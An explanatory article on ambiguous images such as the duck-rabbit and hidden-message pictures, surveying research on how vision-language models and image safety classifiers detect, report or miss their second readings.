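# Ambiguous images in vision-language models and image safety classifiers

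## What makes an image ambiguous, and what a model does with an image

An ambiguous image is one with more than one reading, or interpretation of what it shows. Psychologists have studied such images for over a century, and painters such as Salvador Dalí made them for effect. They have recently become a practical concern too, because software now screens many of the images that people upload to websites. If the software detects only one reading of an ambiguous image, it allows or blocks the image without accounting for the others.

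The best-known example is the duck-rabbit, a line drawing of an animal's head. Two long shapes stick out from one side of the head, and a viewer can see them as a duck's beak or as the ears of a rabbit facing the other way. A German humour magazine printed the earliest known version in 1892. The psychologist Joseph Jastrow later wrote about it, and the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein made it famous.

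*Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a familiar example of another kind of ambiguous image, a computer-generated scene of well-dressed people walking through a busy city street at night. When the picture is shrunk or seen from a distance, the arrangement of their clothing spells the word "OBEY". Viewers don't have to choose between the street and the word, but many will miss the word. Most published safety tests use pictures like this one, while much of the psychology concerns pictures like the duck-rabbit, and findings about one kind do not automatically apply to the other.

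### Bistable and layered images

A bistable image has two readings that exclude each other, both supported by the same parts of the image. Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (MLLM is another name for the vision-language models described below), describe the duck-rabbit as a single region with two possible identities. People report seeing one animal at a time, and after a while they switch to the other. Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, describe this switching as seemingly random. In the strict usage set out in *Top-down influences on ambiguous perception*, "bistable" means having exactly two readings and "multistable" means having more, though many writers treat the words as synonyms.

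A layered image has a surface scene, which a viewer notices first, and a second shape or text formed by the image's larger structure. The term "surface scene" comes from Qu and colleagues.

One way to tell an image with rival readings from a layered image is to try to describe the whole picture in a single true sentence. "People on a street, whose clothes spell OBEY" works. "A duck that is also a rabbit" doesn't, because it describes the trick rather than an animal. The difference matters for scoring. "A duck" is a correct answer even though "a rabbit" would be too, but an answer that mentions only the street misses something that is plainly in the picture once you know where to look. People miss hidden messages too. In about a third of the layered images that Qu and colleagues collected, their three annotators found the message only after seeing blurred or shrunken copies.

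### The kinds in between

Several other sorts of double picture lie between these two, and the borders are softer than the names suggest.

Rubin's vase, a figure-ground image devised by the Danish psychologist Edgar Rubin around 1915, shows either a white vase or two black profiles facing each other. *The Aesthetic Appreciation of Multi-Stable Images* (Saracbasi and Hecht, 2025) traces the effect to the border that the two areas share. The border becomes the outline of whichever area the viewer sees as the figure, and the other area becomes shapeless background. Viewers are more likely to see an area as the figure if it is convex, symmetrical or enclosed. Figure-ground images count as bistable because the two readings exclude each other. However, the vase and the faces occupy different parts of the picture, and Takatsuki and colleagues note that viewers can more readily interpret such a picture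 as containing two things than they can the duck-rabbit.

Other images look like different things depending on how they are held. In *Visual Anagrams*, Geng, Park and Owens (2023) used an image generator to make pictures that show something different when their pixels are rearranged. The simplest rearrangement is turning or flipping the picture, but they also made jigsaw puzzles with two correct solutions. A picture that changes when turned may not be very ambiguous in its two intended positions, but it can be at angles between them. Takatsuki and colleagues made 50 duck-and-rabbit anagrams and looked for the angle at which a model's answer switches from one animal to the other. They used the ones that switched as new bistable images that no model could have memorised from the web.

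Hybrid images change with viewing distance, and they depend on the difference between coarse and fine detail. Coarse detail is the broad pattern of light and dark that survives when you squint. Fine detail is the sharp edges and textures that squinting removes. Engineers speak of low and high spatial frequencies, the frequency being the number of times that brightness alternates across the picture. Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, took the coarse detail of one picture and the fine detail of another and added them together:

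H = I₁ · G₁ + I₂ · (1 − G₂)

I₁ and I₂ are the two pictures, expressed as frequencies. G₁ is a filter that lets only coarse detail through, and 1 − G₂ lets through only the fine detail that a blur would remove. One hybrid made this way looks like a bicycle from close up, where the motorcycle looks like shadows, and like a motorcycle from a few metres away, where the eye can't make out the bicycle's thin lines.

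Viewing time has a similar effect to distance. In earlier experiments that Oliva and colleagues describe, people who saw a hybrid for 30 milliseconds named the coarse picture. Given 150 milliseconds, they named the fine one first, and they did not realise that the image had two interpretations. Vision models behave in broadly the same way, at least for simple objects. In *CNNs and Transformers Perceive Hybrid Images Similar to Humans* (2022), their answers on 63,000 hybrids of fruit qualitatively matched what people see.

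The street scene also relies on this. Its coarse detail forms the word and its fine detail forms the passers-by, so shrinking the picture brings the word out. A layered image differs from a hybrid when viewed up close. According to Oliva and colleagues, viewers of a good hybrid find it almost impossible to switch deliberately to the other picture without moving, whereas someone who has spotted "OBEY" can usually keep seeing it along with the street.

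Blends of two concepts are the least visually ambiguous of these images. Saracbasi and Hecht draw on an older taxonomy of ambiguity by Kaplan and Kris, which includes an "integrative" type in which both meanings combine into one interpretation. If a teapot's spout is an elephant's trunk, for example, the viewer sees an elephant-teapot straight away, and any remaining question is about what the combination means.

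### Cases that only look similar

Size and colour illusions are errors that measurement can expose. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and a ruler shows that they are equal. Tyler (2022), in *The Nature of Illusions*, bases a definition on this kind of check, calling an experience an illusion when the person having it can verify that it is wrong. Measurement cannot show whether the duck-rabbit drawing is a duck. Tyler also calls it an illusion, but lists it under ambiguity, separately from distortions such as Müller-Lyer. Richard Gregory's *Perceptual illusions and brain models* similarly distinguishes distortions of size or shape from "alternative interpretations of the image".

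Adversarial examples are images whose pixel values someone has altered slightly so that a model mislabels them. A person looking at an altered photograph of a cat still sees only a cat, so the image is unambiguous and the mislabeling is a fault in the model.

Everyone recognises some symbols but interprets them differently. A thumbs-up, for example, is friendly in some places and rude in others. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) separate what an image shows from how it is judged. They had three models record plain facts about each image, such as whether it contains a real weapon or a medical setting, and then applied written rules to those facts to decide whether to block the image. All three models agreed on 97.5% of the facts. Yet 262 of the 265 test images were acceptable under some policies and blocked under others, even though the content of each image stayed the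 same.

| Kind | Harmless example | What decides, or what makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Bistable | Duck-rabbit drawing | The same lines make either animal; the viewer sees one at a time |
| Figure-ground (also bistable) | Vase or two faces | Which area owns the shared border |
| Visual anagram | A duck that becomes a rabbit after a turn | Which way up the picture is |
| Hybrid | Bicycle from close up, motorcycle from afar | Viewing distance |
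| Layered | Street scene whose clothing spells a word | Noticing the larger shape |
| Blend | Teapot with an elephant's trunk for a spout | What the combination means |
| Size or colour illusion | Equal lines that look unequal | Nothing, once you measure |
| Invisible pixel change | Cat photograph that a model labels as a toaster | People see only the cat |
| Disputed symbol | Thumbs-up | Local convention, or the policy in force |

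### From pixels to an answer

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. It usually has three parts: a vision encoder that turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a small connecting network, and a large language model that processes those vectors alongside the user's words. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this design for one widely used family of open models.

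*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives figures for one example, Google's Gemma 3. The model cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid of patches, or 4,096 patches of 14 × 14 pixels each. The vision encoder produces one vector per patch, mixing in information from the other patches. The model then averages neighbouring vectors down to a 16 × 16 grid, so 256 "visual tokens" represent the whole image, each corresponding to a square 56 pixels on a side. Finally, it converts the tokens to the vector size that the language model expects and places them in the language model's input, where they are processed much like words.

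Designs differ in how much they compress the image. Qwen3-VL merges only four neighbouring vectors into each token and also passes information from several depths of the encoder to the language model. But in any design of this kind, a large shape spans many tokens, and the model has to put it together from them. A face in the crowd might fit into one or two tokens, while a letter that fills a quarter of the picture takes up dozens.

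The most common encoder in this field is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet and released in 2021. Panagopoulou and colleagues call it a contrastive model, meaning that training pulls the vector of an image towards the vector of its own text and pushes it away from the vectors of other texts. This produces a shared space in which closeness measures how well a text fits an image. Given the duck-rabbit and the captions "a duck" and "a rabbit", CLIP returns a score for each caption, but it does not write text itself. To get sentences, developers attach the encoder to a language model, as in LLaVA-1.5, a much-studied open VLM. *Counting Circuits* (2026) calls the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 a "visual tokenizer".

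Brown and Hoang (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, report that most vision-language models still use a pretrained vision encoder, while some recent ones train the encoder together with the language model or leave it out. In their controlled comparison, a model without an encoder did worse at visual understanding, even when they enlarged the rest of the model to make up for the missing parameters.

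In the last step, the language model writes its answer piece by piece, giving each possible next word a probability. For the duck-rabbit, "duck" and "rabbit" can both have substantial probability, though models usually report only one.

### Safety classifiers and prompted models

A safety classifier labels content as allowed or harmful under a written policy. A platform can buy or train a dedicated classifier, or it can put the policy in a general VLM's prompt and have the model label the content.

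Many dedicated classifiers work from a fixed list of categories. Microsoft's image moderation service, one of those that Qu and colleagues tested, grades each picture on a scale that runs up to "very likely" for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The list is the same for every customer, which is awkward when, say, a medical site and a children's game want different rules. Newer classifiers take the rule as an input. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a small one that receives an instruction about strictness, a yes-or-no question such as whether the content promotes violence, and the content itself, which can be an image. It writes no explanation. The program reads off the raw scores that the model gives to the words "yes" and "no", here z_yes and z_no, and turns them into one number between 0 and 1:

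s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The classifier flags an image as harmful if s is at least 0.5. For example, raw scores of 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no" give an s of about 0.73, so the classifier flags the image. A platform that worries more about missing harmful images could lower the threshold, but this would cause more false alarms.

A prompted VLM is more flexible. It can describe what it sees and give reasons, and a new policy requires only a new paragraph of text. But its answers are less tidy and tend to run long. When Qu and colleagues asked nine VLMs for only a yes or no, they sometimes got long, unstructured replies and had to train another model to classify them.

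A dedicated classifier can be faster than a general model without being less accurate. Song and colleagues tested both kinds of model on 2,000 combinations of an image and a set of policies. Llama Guard 4, a dedicated classifier from Meta, took 0.28 seconds per image and was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. The best general model, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reached 74% but took about six seconds. Their own dedicated classifier, which they trained on pairs of policies that give opposite verdicts on the same picture, reached 78% in 0.16 seconds. People scored 89%. So the older classifiers did badly on this test because of their training, not because they were small or specialised.

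Image safety classifiers and VLMs often have the same basic architecture. Shieldstral is itself a compact language model with image input, and every open-source moderation model that Qu and colleagues examined uses the same general type of image encoder as the VLMs. If the encoder loses a hidden word, a better-written policy applied afterward will not recover it.

### Recall, specificity and balanced accuracy

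A safety classifier's recall is the share of harmful images that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless images that it does not flag. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two.

Suppose a test has ten images, two harmful and eight harmless. The classifier flags one of the harmful images and two of the harmless ones.

- Recall is 1/2, or 50%.
- Specificity is 6/8, or 75%.
- Balanced accuracy is (50% + 75%) / 2, or 62.5%.

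Plain accuracy, the share of all images it got right, is 7/10. That looks better, but a program that never flags anything would get 8/10 on the same test without catching any harmful images. That program's balanced accuracy would be 50%, the average of 0% recall and 100% specificity. A program that flags everything would also score 50%.

Specificity is especially important for double images because the technique itself is harmless. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) shows two pictures made with the same technique and the same scene, one hiding the letter "L" and the other an extremist symbol. A classifier that learned to flag any hidden shape would flag both, so Chen and Soydaner include hidden digits along with the hateful material and report balanced accuracy. Qu and colleagues' main test of existing moderation tools contains only hateful images, so the "accuracy" they report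 there is really recall, and a program that flagged every image would score 1.0.

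## How vision-language models choose between two readings

Recall and specificity require each test image to have a single known correct label. The duck-rabbit has two, so researchers don't mark a model's answers right or wrong. They measure how strongly the model favours each animal, then change the picture or the question and measure again. Nearly all of this work uses bistable images, so the results may not hold for layered ones.

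The models in these experiments encode a still picture once and then write, so they have no equivalent of the switching between readings that people experience. Takatsuki and colleagues note that telling a model to look again, or sampling another answer with more randomness, can change the reply, but the new reply still comes from the same encoding.

### First impressions

In 2024, Panagopoulou and colleagues ran the largest test up to that time, on models that are now old. They tested 12 models from six families, including CLIP and LLaVA-1.5. The 29 images included several versions each of Rubin's vase, the duck-rabbit, the Necker cube (a wire-frame cube that can be seen from above or below) and a drawing of a woman who looks either young or old.

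The main measurements compared how well two labels fitted the picture, according to each model. Suppose a model gives a vase drawing log-probabilities of −4.5 for "a vase" and −7.8 for "two faces". The exponential formula that Shieldstral applies to its "yes" and "no" scores turns these into about 96% for the vase and about 4% for the faces. The percentages always add up to 100, so one label wins even when neither fits well.

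Most models clearly favored one reading. The averages across all 12 models were milder (64% for the faces over the vase, 61% for the duck over the rabbit, and 51% for the young woman over the old one), partly because strong preferences in different models cancelled out. The Idefics models and the larger LLaVA-1.5 were the most balanced.

The language model attached to the encoder seems to explain much of the disagreement. Two of the 12 models used the language model Flan-T5, and their preferences across the images were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.96. Versions of BLIP-2 that used a different language model, OPT, correlated with its Flan-T5 version at only 0.41 and 0.52, even though they had learned from the same images and captions.

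The CLIP results call for more caution because all three variants gave exactly the same probabilities, although they cut images into patches of different sizes and one was trained on different data. Panagopoulou and colleagues attribute this to the shared architecture. But identical numbers from separately trained models are surprising, and a mistake in the test code would also explain them.

The models' first impressions did not match people's very well, but for most images the human data came from only three student annotators. The comparison is stronger for the vase images, because an earlier study had shown eight versions of the vase to 70 people. Those people favoured the faces in two versions where the profiles were not uniform, and the vase in two others where the faces merged into a continuous background. The models also favoured the faces in the first pair, but they favoured them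 just as much in two versions with uniform profiles, and they showed no preference for the vase where people did.

### Changing the picture

Panagopoulou and colleagues also made 121 altered copies of each image. Changes in brightness, colour tint and resolution barely affected most models' preferences. Most models had similar preferences even at the extreme setting, where the image becomes a single flat colour. With no drawing visible, those preferences must come from the labels, so some of the preference measured in this experiment was unrelated to the drawings.

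Panagopoulou and colleagues rotated each image in steps of 10 degrees and found that this shifted the models' readings much more than any colour change did. Takatsuki and colleagues used steps of one degree. They asked each model to list every animal in the image, started its answer with "I see a", and recorded the probabilities of the possible next words. They mainly tested five LLaVA models that share one CLIP encoder, and repeated the tests on four models from other families.

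Every model gave "duck" or "bird" a higher probability than "rabbit" when the duck-rabbit was upright, but a slight rotation put the rabbit ahead. For 37 to 44 of the 50 generated duck-rabbits, depending on the model, the answer reversed at an identifiable angle, much as it does for people. As a control, Takatsuki and colleagues rotated pictures in the same style that showed a duck and a rabbit side by side. The answers to these did not reverse, so the reversal depends on the ambiguity and not just on the rotation.

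Takatsuki and colleagues could also shift the models' answers with a small red circle. They moved it across the duck-rabbit drawing and recorded how far each model leaned towards either animal at each position. A circle near the rabbit's mouth raised the rabbit's score, and one near the duck's beak raised the duck's. The resulting map resembles one from an eye-tracking study of where people look when they see each animal. All five LLaVA models behaved this way, but of the four others only SmolVLM and IDEFICS2 shifted towards the rabbit in the expected place. Takatsuki and colleagues suggest that the LLaVA models' shared encoder may explain the difference, since earlier work had found that CLIP responds to red circles as if they were pointers.

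### Changing the words

Hints in the question also affect which animal a model reports. Takatsuki and colleagues added either a spelling hint, such as "It starts with 'r'", or a hint about meaning, such as "It's Easter". Both made the model more likely to name the intended animal, and the spelling hints had a larger effect. An older study that Takatsuki and colleagues cite found that people were also more likely to see the rabbit at Easter.

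To test whether the model was ignoring the picture and just following the hint, Takatsuki and colleagues gave the same hints with pictures that showed only the other animal. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, spelling hints raised the probability of the hinted animal to between 23% and 43% on ambiguous images, but it stayed at 3% to 5% when that animal was absent. Hinting at "d" beside a picture of a rabbit did lower the rabbit's probability, but most of the lost probability went to other animals beginning with "d", such as deer, dogs and donkeys. At least in these small models and with hints this gentle, a hint can shift probability between two readings that the picture supports, but it doesn't make the hinted animal likely when the picture lacks it.

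Negative hints worked poorly. "It doesn't start with 'd'" had little effect, and saying that it was not Easter did not reverse the push towards the rabbit. SmolVLM hardly responded to hints. Its strongest spelling hint moved the rabbit's probability by less than one percentage point, compared with roughly 10 to 40 points for the other models.

The results of Panagopoulou and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that wording mattered more than any change to the picture. They tried seven ways of introducing the labels, such as "A photo of" and "This is a". The average preference for the duck barely changed, going from 61.3% to 61.1%, though individual models' preferences changed much more, and in different directions. Replacing the labels with synonyms raised the average for the duck from 61% to 81%. The largest change was for a drawing that shows either a grimacing face or a beggar.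 Preference for the face rose from 26% to 94% with the synonyms, which included "panhandler" for the beggar. Panagopoulou and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of that word. If they are right, the picture had little to do with the change, and a classifier that compares an image with category names could have the same weakness whenever one of the names is unusual.

### Naming one animal

A model that favors one reading might still report both. Takatsuki and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps the several most probable continuations of a sentence instead of only the best one. They then separately added up the probabilities of the continuations that named one animal and of those that named two or more.

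On generated duck-rabbits, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave continuations naming several animals only about 10% of the probability near the angle where the two readings are most evenly matched, and less at other angles. On control images with two animals side by side, it gave them at least 98%. The model therefore readily lists two animals when there are two, but usually names only one in a duck-rabbit, even when asked to list *every* animal. Starting its answer with the less favoured animal didn't help much. After "I see a rabbit", the most likely continuation was a full stop or something like "in the image", well ahead of "and a bird".

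One explanation is that the models treat the drawing as a single object that can have only one name. Takatsuki and colleagues asked the models how many objects each image contained. The table gives the results for two of the five LLaVA models, including results for the raven-bear, a figure-ground drawing that can be seen as either a bird or a bear.

| Image | LLaVA-1.5-7B: answers "1" object | LLaVA-1.5-7B: names several animals | LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B: answers "1" object | LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B: names several animals |
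|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic duck-rabbit | 88% | 7% | 99% | 0% |
| Generated duck-rabbits | 88% | 12% | 96% | 0% |
| Raven-bear | 18% | 51% | 94% | 0% |
| Duck beside a rabbit | 1% | 98% | 3% | 99% |

The raven-bear row is the most informative. Three of the five models were unsure that it contained a single object and put 43% to 51% of their probability on naming both animals, while the two that counted one object named one animal. This match doesn't prove that counting affects naming or the reverse, and Takatsuki and colleagues then tested for causation by intervening inside the network.

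Telling the models that "There are two animals" made some of them more likely to name several animals. The share for naming several rose to between 37% and 56% in the two LLaVA-1.5 models and to between 13% and 19% in several others, but hardly changed in Qwen2-VL, SmolVLM and IDEFICS2. With a more open request to describe the image, with or without an instruction to think step by step, descriptions of one animal generally remained more common.

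### Naming neither

Sometimes a model gives no reading at all. Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, sampled 40 captions for each of 83 bistable images from one model, LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, for a total of 3,320. The questions were neutral, such as "What is in this image?", and a second language model sorted the captions by the reading they gave. The images included all 29 from Panagopoulou and colleagues and 53 from AmbiBench, a collection of 2,238 ambiguous images that Ma and colleagues assembled in 2026. Ma and colleagues used AmbiBench to test models directly, and Agate reports that a small one, InternVL3-2B, reached 29% accuracy before they altered its internal workings.

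For 38 of the 83 images, one reading clearly dominated. For ten images, at least 95% of the captions mentioned neither reading. All 40 captions of a Necker cube described it as "a wireframe drawing of a cube", without saying whether the viewer was above or below it. Some captions described the young-or-old woman as a line drawing of "a person".

Agate then asked the model about these ten images again, this time with a forced choice between the two readings, and it picked one for every image. It favoured one reading by 70 to 30 or more for seven images and split close to evenly for the other three, which were all Necker cubes.

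Agate takes this as evidence that the model had information about both readings and didn't report it when asked neutrally. The forced choice alone can't establish that, because a model with no information about the cube's orientation would also have to choose, and guessing would produce an even split. Forced-choice preferences also don't necessarily depend on the drawing. When Panagopoulou and colleagues gave models two labels and a flat-colour image with no drawing, the models kept their preferences. Agate's better evidence comes from measurements inside the vision encoder. The captions do establish that a neutral description can be accurate without mentioning either reading, so the omission of a reading is weak evidence that the picture doesn't support it.

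### The memorisation objection

The duck-rabbit is common online, usually with a caption explaining the illusion. A model that answers "duck" may therefore be repeating what it learned about the picture, with little analysis of the lines themselves.

For *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) made a look-alike without the trick for each of ten well-known illusions, including the duck-rabbit. One look-alike was an ordinary duck, and another was a pair of lines that really were unequal in length. He asked eight models the same questions about both versions. The three leading systems (GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini) treated most of the look-alikes as illusions. They did the same with some of the plain control images, which he had drawn only to check that the models could compare two shapes. When he began the question with "In the following visual illusion", they called nearly all the look-alikes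 illusions.

Ten image sets are a small sample, and the models have since been replaced. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, ran a much larger version of the test on 15 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. They made altered copies of 27 classic illusions of size, colour and orientation in which the correct answer was reversed. For example, two circles that had been equal now differed. They asked each question in two opposite forms ("the same?" and "different?") and gave credit only when a model got both right.

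GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the originals and 4.5% on the altered copies. It mostly kept giving the answer that would have been right for the famous version. Small differences are hard to spot in any picture, so Sun and colleagues also made matched pairs of images without the misleading surroundings. GPT-5 dropped there too, from 96.6% to 52.2%. They divided one drop by the other:

R = (91.72 − 4.45) / (96.55 − 52.24) ≈ 1.97

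A value well above 1 means that the illusion's familiar look hurts the model more than the difficulty of the comparison does. Claude Opus 4.1 had a value of about 1. The smallest model tested, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had a value of 0.13 because it was already poor at the originals. Memory was therefore not the main problem for every model. Its effect was worst in some of the most capable models, which are the ones people would most like to rely on. GPT-5's score on the altered illusions stayed between 0% and 5% however large the alteration was.

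Telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its score on altered size illusions by 64 points but lowered its score on the originals by 84. The instruction mostly changed which answer the model gave regardless of the image.

These figures show how strongly a familiar-looking image can influence a model's answer, but they can't be applied directly to the duck-rabbit, which has no single correct answer. Familiarity can also mislead models outside illusions. A team including Nguyen and Kim found that leading models failed to notice a fourth stripe added to the three-stripe Adidas logo and averaged 17% accuracy on counting questions about altered versions of familiar things.

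Tests on generated images, which no model can have memorised, are the best reply so far to the memorisation objection. From 100 candidates, Takatsuki and colleagues kept the 50 that an outside model reliably recognised as a duck at one angle and a rabbit at another. On these images, the models still changed their answer with rotation, responded to hints and named one animal at a time.

Resemblance to the original drawing is unlikely to fully explain the results for the new duck-rabbits, although it did mislead the models in Ullman's test. A model that had only matched the drawing to a remembered caption would not be expected to change its answer at a particular angle, and none of the models described the original duck-rabbit as an illusion when asked an open question. Memorisation is harder to rule out for the raven-bear result, which rests on a single published drawing. Takatsuki and colleagues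 explain that it is harder to generate new figure-ground images that stay ambiguous.

### Where people and classifiers draw the line

Generated images also let researchers vary the ambiguity gradually. For *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) produced 300 pictures by mixing the text vectors for "a duck" and "a rabbit" before passing them to an image generator. A mixing value α of 0.3 means 30% rabbit and 70% duck. These pictures are closer to blends than to the classic duck-rabbit, since many show a creature with features of both animals.

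Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and then chose "duck" or "rabbit". Eight image classifiers judged the same pictures. These were not vision-language models. They sort pictures into the 1,000 fixed categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hu and colleagues averaged the probabilities for the duck categories and for the rabbit categories, compared the two, and turned the result into simulated yes-or-no answers so that they could analyse people and machines in the same way. To each set of answers they fitted an S-shaped curve, which in simplified form is:

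P(rabbit | α) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α − α₀)))

α₀ is the mixture at which "duck" and "rabbit" are equally likely, and β sets how abruptly the answers change around that point. A perfectly centred judge has an α₀ of 0.5.

People switched from "duck" to "rabbit" near an even mixture, with boundaries between 0.47 and 0.49 depending on how strongly the text steered the image generator. The classifiers' boundaries were between 0.36 and 0.46, so they switched while the mixture contained more duck. Their curves were also generally steeper. At one middle setting, people switched at 0.48 and ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, at about 0.42. Given the steepness of its curve, ResNet-50 would label a picture that divided people evenly as a rabbit roughly 85% of the time. If a platform wanted to catch ducks, a filter with this boundary would let through most of the pictures that half the viewers saw as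 ducks.

Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with elephants and rabbits. People were again closer to the midpoint than the classifiers were, though by a smaller margin. One old classifier, AlexNet, leaned towards the elephant instead.

The midpoint is a convention based on the way CLIP arranges words, and a half-and-half mixture of vectors may not produce a half-and-half picture. The direct comparison between people and classifiers doesn't depend on the midpoint, but the choice of categories may have influenced it. Hu and colleagues used only two duck categories, "drake" and "red-breasted merganser". An ordinary brown or white duck might fit neither very well, which would push the result towards the rabbit. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the gap comes from the classifiers' training or from the generated pictures.

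### Reading a single answer

None of the bistable experiments described here tested the strongest models of late 2026. Apart from CLIP, Panagopoulou and colleagues, Takatsuki and colleagues, and Agate tested only open models whose language models have at most 13 billion parameters. Even the illusion tests included no models newer than 2025. Newer models may well list both animals more readily, if only because their training data contains more about duck-rabbits. That result would be hard to interpret without new images, given how much GPT-5 relied on memory.

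None of the tests used a safety classifier or an image with a harmful reading. But a platform that prompts a general model to moderate images relies on the same kind of answer, so the results give it reasons to be careful. If the model answers "a duck" when asked "What does this image show?", the platform learns which reading the model gave for that wording and angle, but not whether it considered a rabbit and ruled it out. Repeating the question is often not enough. If a model mentions the second reading in 5% of its answers, ten independent attempts have only about a 40% chance of producing it at least once.

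Asking directly about the reading that matters looks more promising, because the one-animal controls suggest that a mild hint won't make a model report something absent. But the models Ullman tested reported illusions in ordinary drawings when the question told them to expect one, and a moderation prompt warning that an image may contain a hidden meaning could cause the same error. A platform would have to measure specificity with the prompt's exact wording, on harmless images that resemble the ambiguous ones.

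None of these studies asked a model "Could this be a duck?" and "Could this be a rabbit?" separately about the same drawing, which would let it answer yes to both. The two-label tests and the forced choices make the readings compete, and a request to list the animals leaves the model to decide how many there are. Safety classifiers more often check for one category at a time, such as weapons.

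## Where the second reading is lost inside the model

When a model describes the duck-rabbit only as a duck, the cause may be a reporting failure or an encoding failure, and the two can produce exactly the same answer. In a reporting failure, the vision encoder passes on evidence for both animals, but the language model describes only one. In an encoding failure, the vectors from the encoder contain little evidence of the rabbit, so the language model has little to report.

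Researchers have mostly found reporting failures in bistable images and encoding failures in layered ones, but some images don't fit that pattern, and a few seem to involve both kinds of failure.

### Looking for what the answer omits

To find where information is lost, researchers usually train a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on a model's internal vectors while leaving the model unchanged. If a probe can tell from the encoder's vectors whether two circles overlap, the vectors contain that information, even if the model answers the question wrongly. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports this result for two small open models. The probes also worked on the output of the small network that connects the encoder to the language model, so the information was lost in the language model. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) added a third probe on the language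 model's output, which locates the loss more precisely.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined this in three VLMs on twelve benchmarks. They could read the evidence for the correct answer from the middle layers of the language model, but it had little effect on the answer until the last layers. When they blurred the pictures in steps, a substantial share of the answers never changed and still counted as correct.

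A gap between what a probe detects and what the model answers can also arise because the model favours one answer whatever the input, as Panagopoulou and colleagues found with flat-colour images. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns that if correcting for this bias closes the gap, the gap is not evidence of a deeper failure. Probe results are therefore more convincing alongside experiments that change something inside the model and test whether its answer changes.

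### Duck features and rabbit features

Agate did both for LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, whose captions of bistable images often favoured one reading or mentioned neither. The model takes its image vectors from the second-to-last layer of a CLIP encoder, so Agate worked on that layer.

Each vector there mixes many properties of a patch. To separate them, Agate trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each vector from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. In simplified form:

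x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a₆₅₅₃₆d₆₅₅₃₆

Here x is the vector for one patch, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and at most 32 of the a's are above zero. Researchers call each direction a feature, and its a measures how active it is in that patch. Ideally a feature corresponds to something a person could name, such as feathers. Agate trained the autoencoder on patches from 200,000 captioned web images, and the autoencoder's rebuilt vectors captured 93% of the variation in images held back for checking.

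Agate then looked for the features that went with each animal. For the duck-rabbit, it compared 26 pictures that showed only a duck with 27 that showed only a rabbit. It scored each feature by the chance that a random duck picture activates it more than a random rabbit picture does. It kept features that scored at least 0.85 whichever single picture was left out, ranked them by how well they also separated the animal from 10,000 random patches, and took the best 15 for each animal as that animal's "pool". It built pools in the same way for five other kinds of bistable image.

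For each ambiguous image, Agate averaged the activity of the 15 features in each pool. A pool counted as active if this average was higher than the pool's median on pictures of the other reading. The duck pool, for example, had to be more active than it is on a typical picture of a rabbit. Both pools were active in 50 of 69 images.

| Image | Both pools active |
|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit | 12 of 12 |
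| Necker cube | 13 of 14 |
| Young or old woman | 7 of 8 |
| Hidden face | 10 of 15 |
| Vase or two faces | 7 of 16 |
| Staircase seen from above or below | 1 of 4 |

The threshold is lenient. Because it is a median, up to half of the plain rabbit pictures would pass the duck threshold, so images with only one reading each could show both pools active up to about half the time. Compared with that baseline, the overall figure of 72% is modest and the vase result provides no evidence. The duck-rabbit and Necker cube results are much stronger, although several of those images are versions of the same drawing. Agate acknowledges that the study still lacks a comparison with randomly chosen features.

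Agate also documents a mistake it made with this method. Almost every feature is exactly zero for almost every patch, so ranking images by activity produces many ties. The first version of the code broke ties by the order of the rows in the data. For the duck-rabbit group, it returned 9,848 candidate rabbit features and 208 candidate duck features, and most of the rabbit features were spurious. The code gave no error message, and Agate found the problem by looking at the images that were supposed to activate the features most.

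### Pushing the model towards the rabbit

To test whether the features affect the caption, Agate added the rabbit direction to the encoder's output and had the model write a caption:

x′ = x + α · r

The vector r is the average of the 15 rabbit directions, and α sets the strength of the push, doubling from 0.5 to 16. Agate calls this steering. Agate accepted a result only if steering did not make the text much less fluent.

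Without steering, 11 of the 12 duck-rabbit captions described a duck. Two described a rabbit at the lowest steering strength and four at the highest, which is the 33% that Agate reports. The effect is real, but the sample is very small, and Agate generated only one caption per image at each strength.

On seven pictures of the young-or-old woman, steering in either direction and at any strength never produced a caption that committed to either age. The steering did reach the language model, because captions at the highest strength mentioned an exaggerated eyelash and a feathery hair ornament, though not her age.

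Agate's abstract calls these pictures "force-balanced", meaning that the model splits about evenly when it has to choose between the readings. The results section contradicts this. In the forced-choice test, the model split evenly only on the Necker cubes, and Agate did not try steering on those. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about images on which the model is evenly divided. The young/old result shows only that steering failed on pictures where the model doesn't mention the distinction when asked neutrally.

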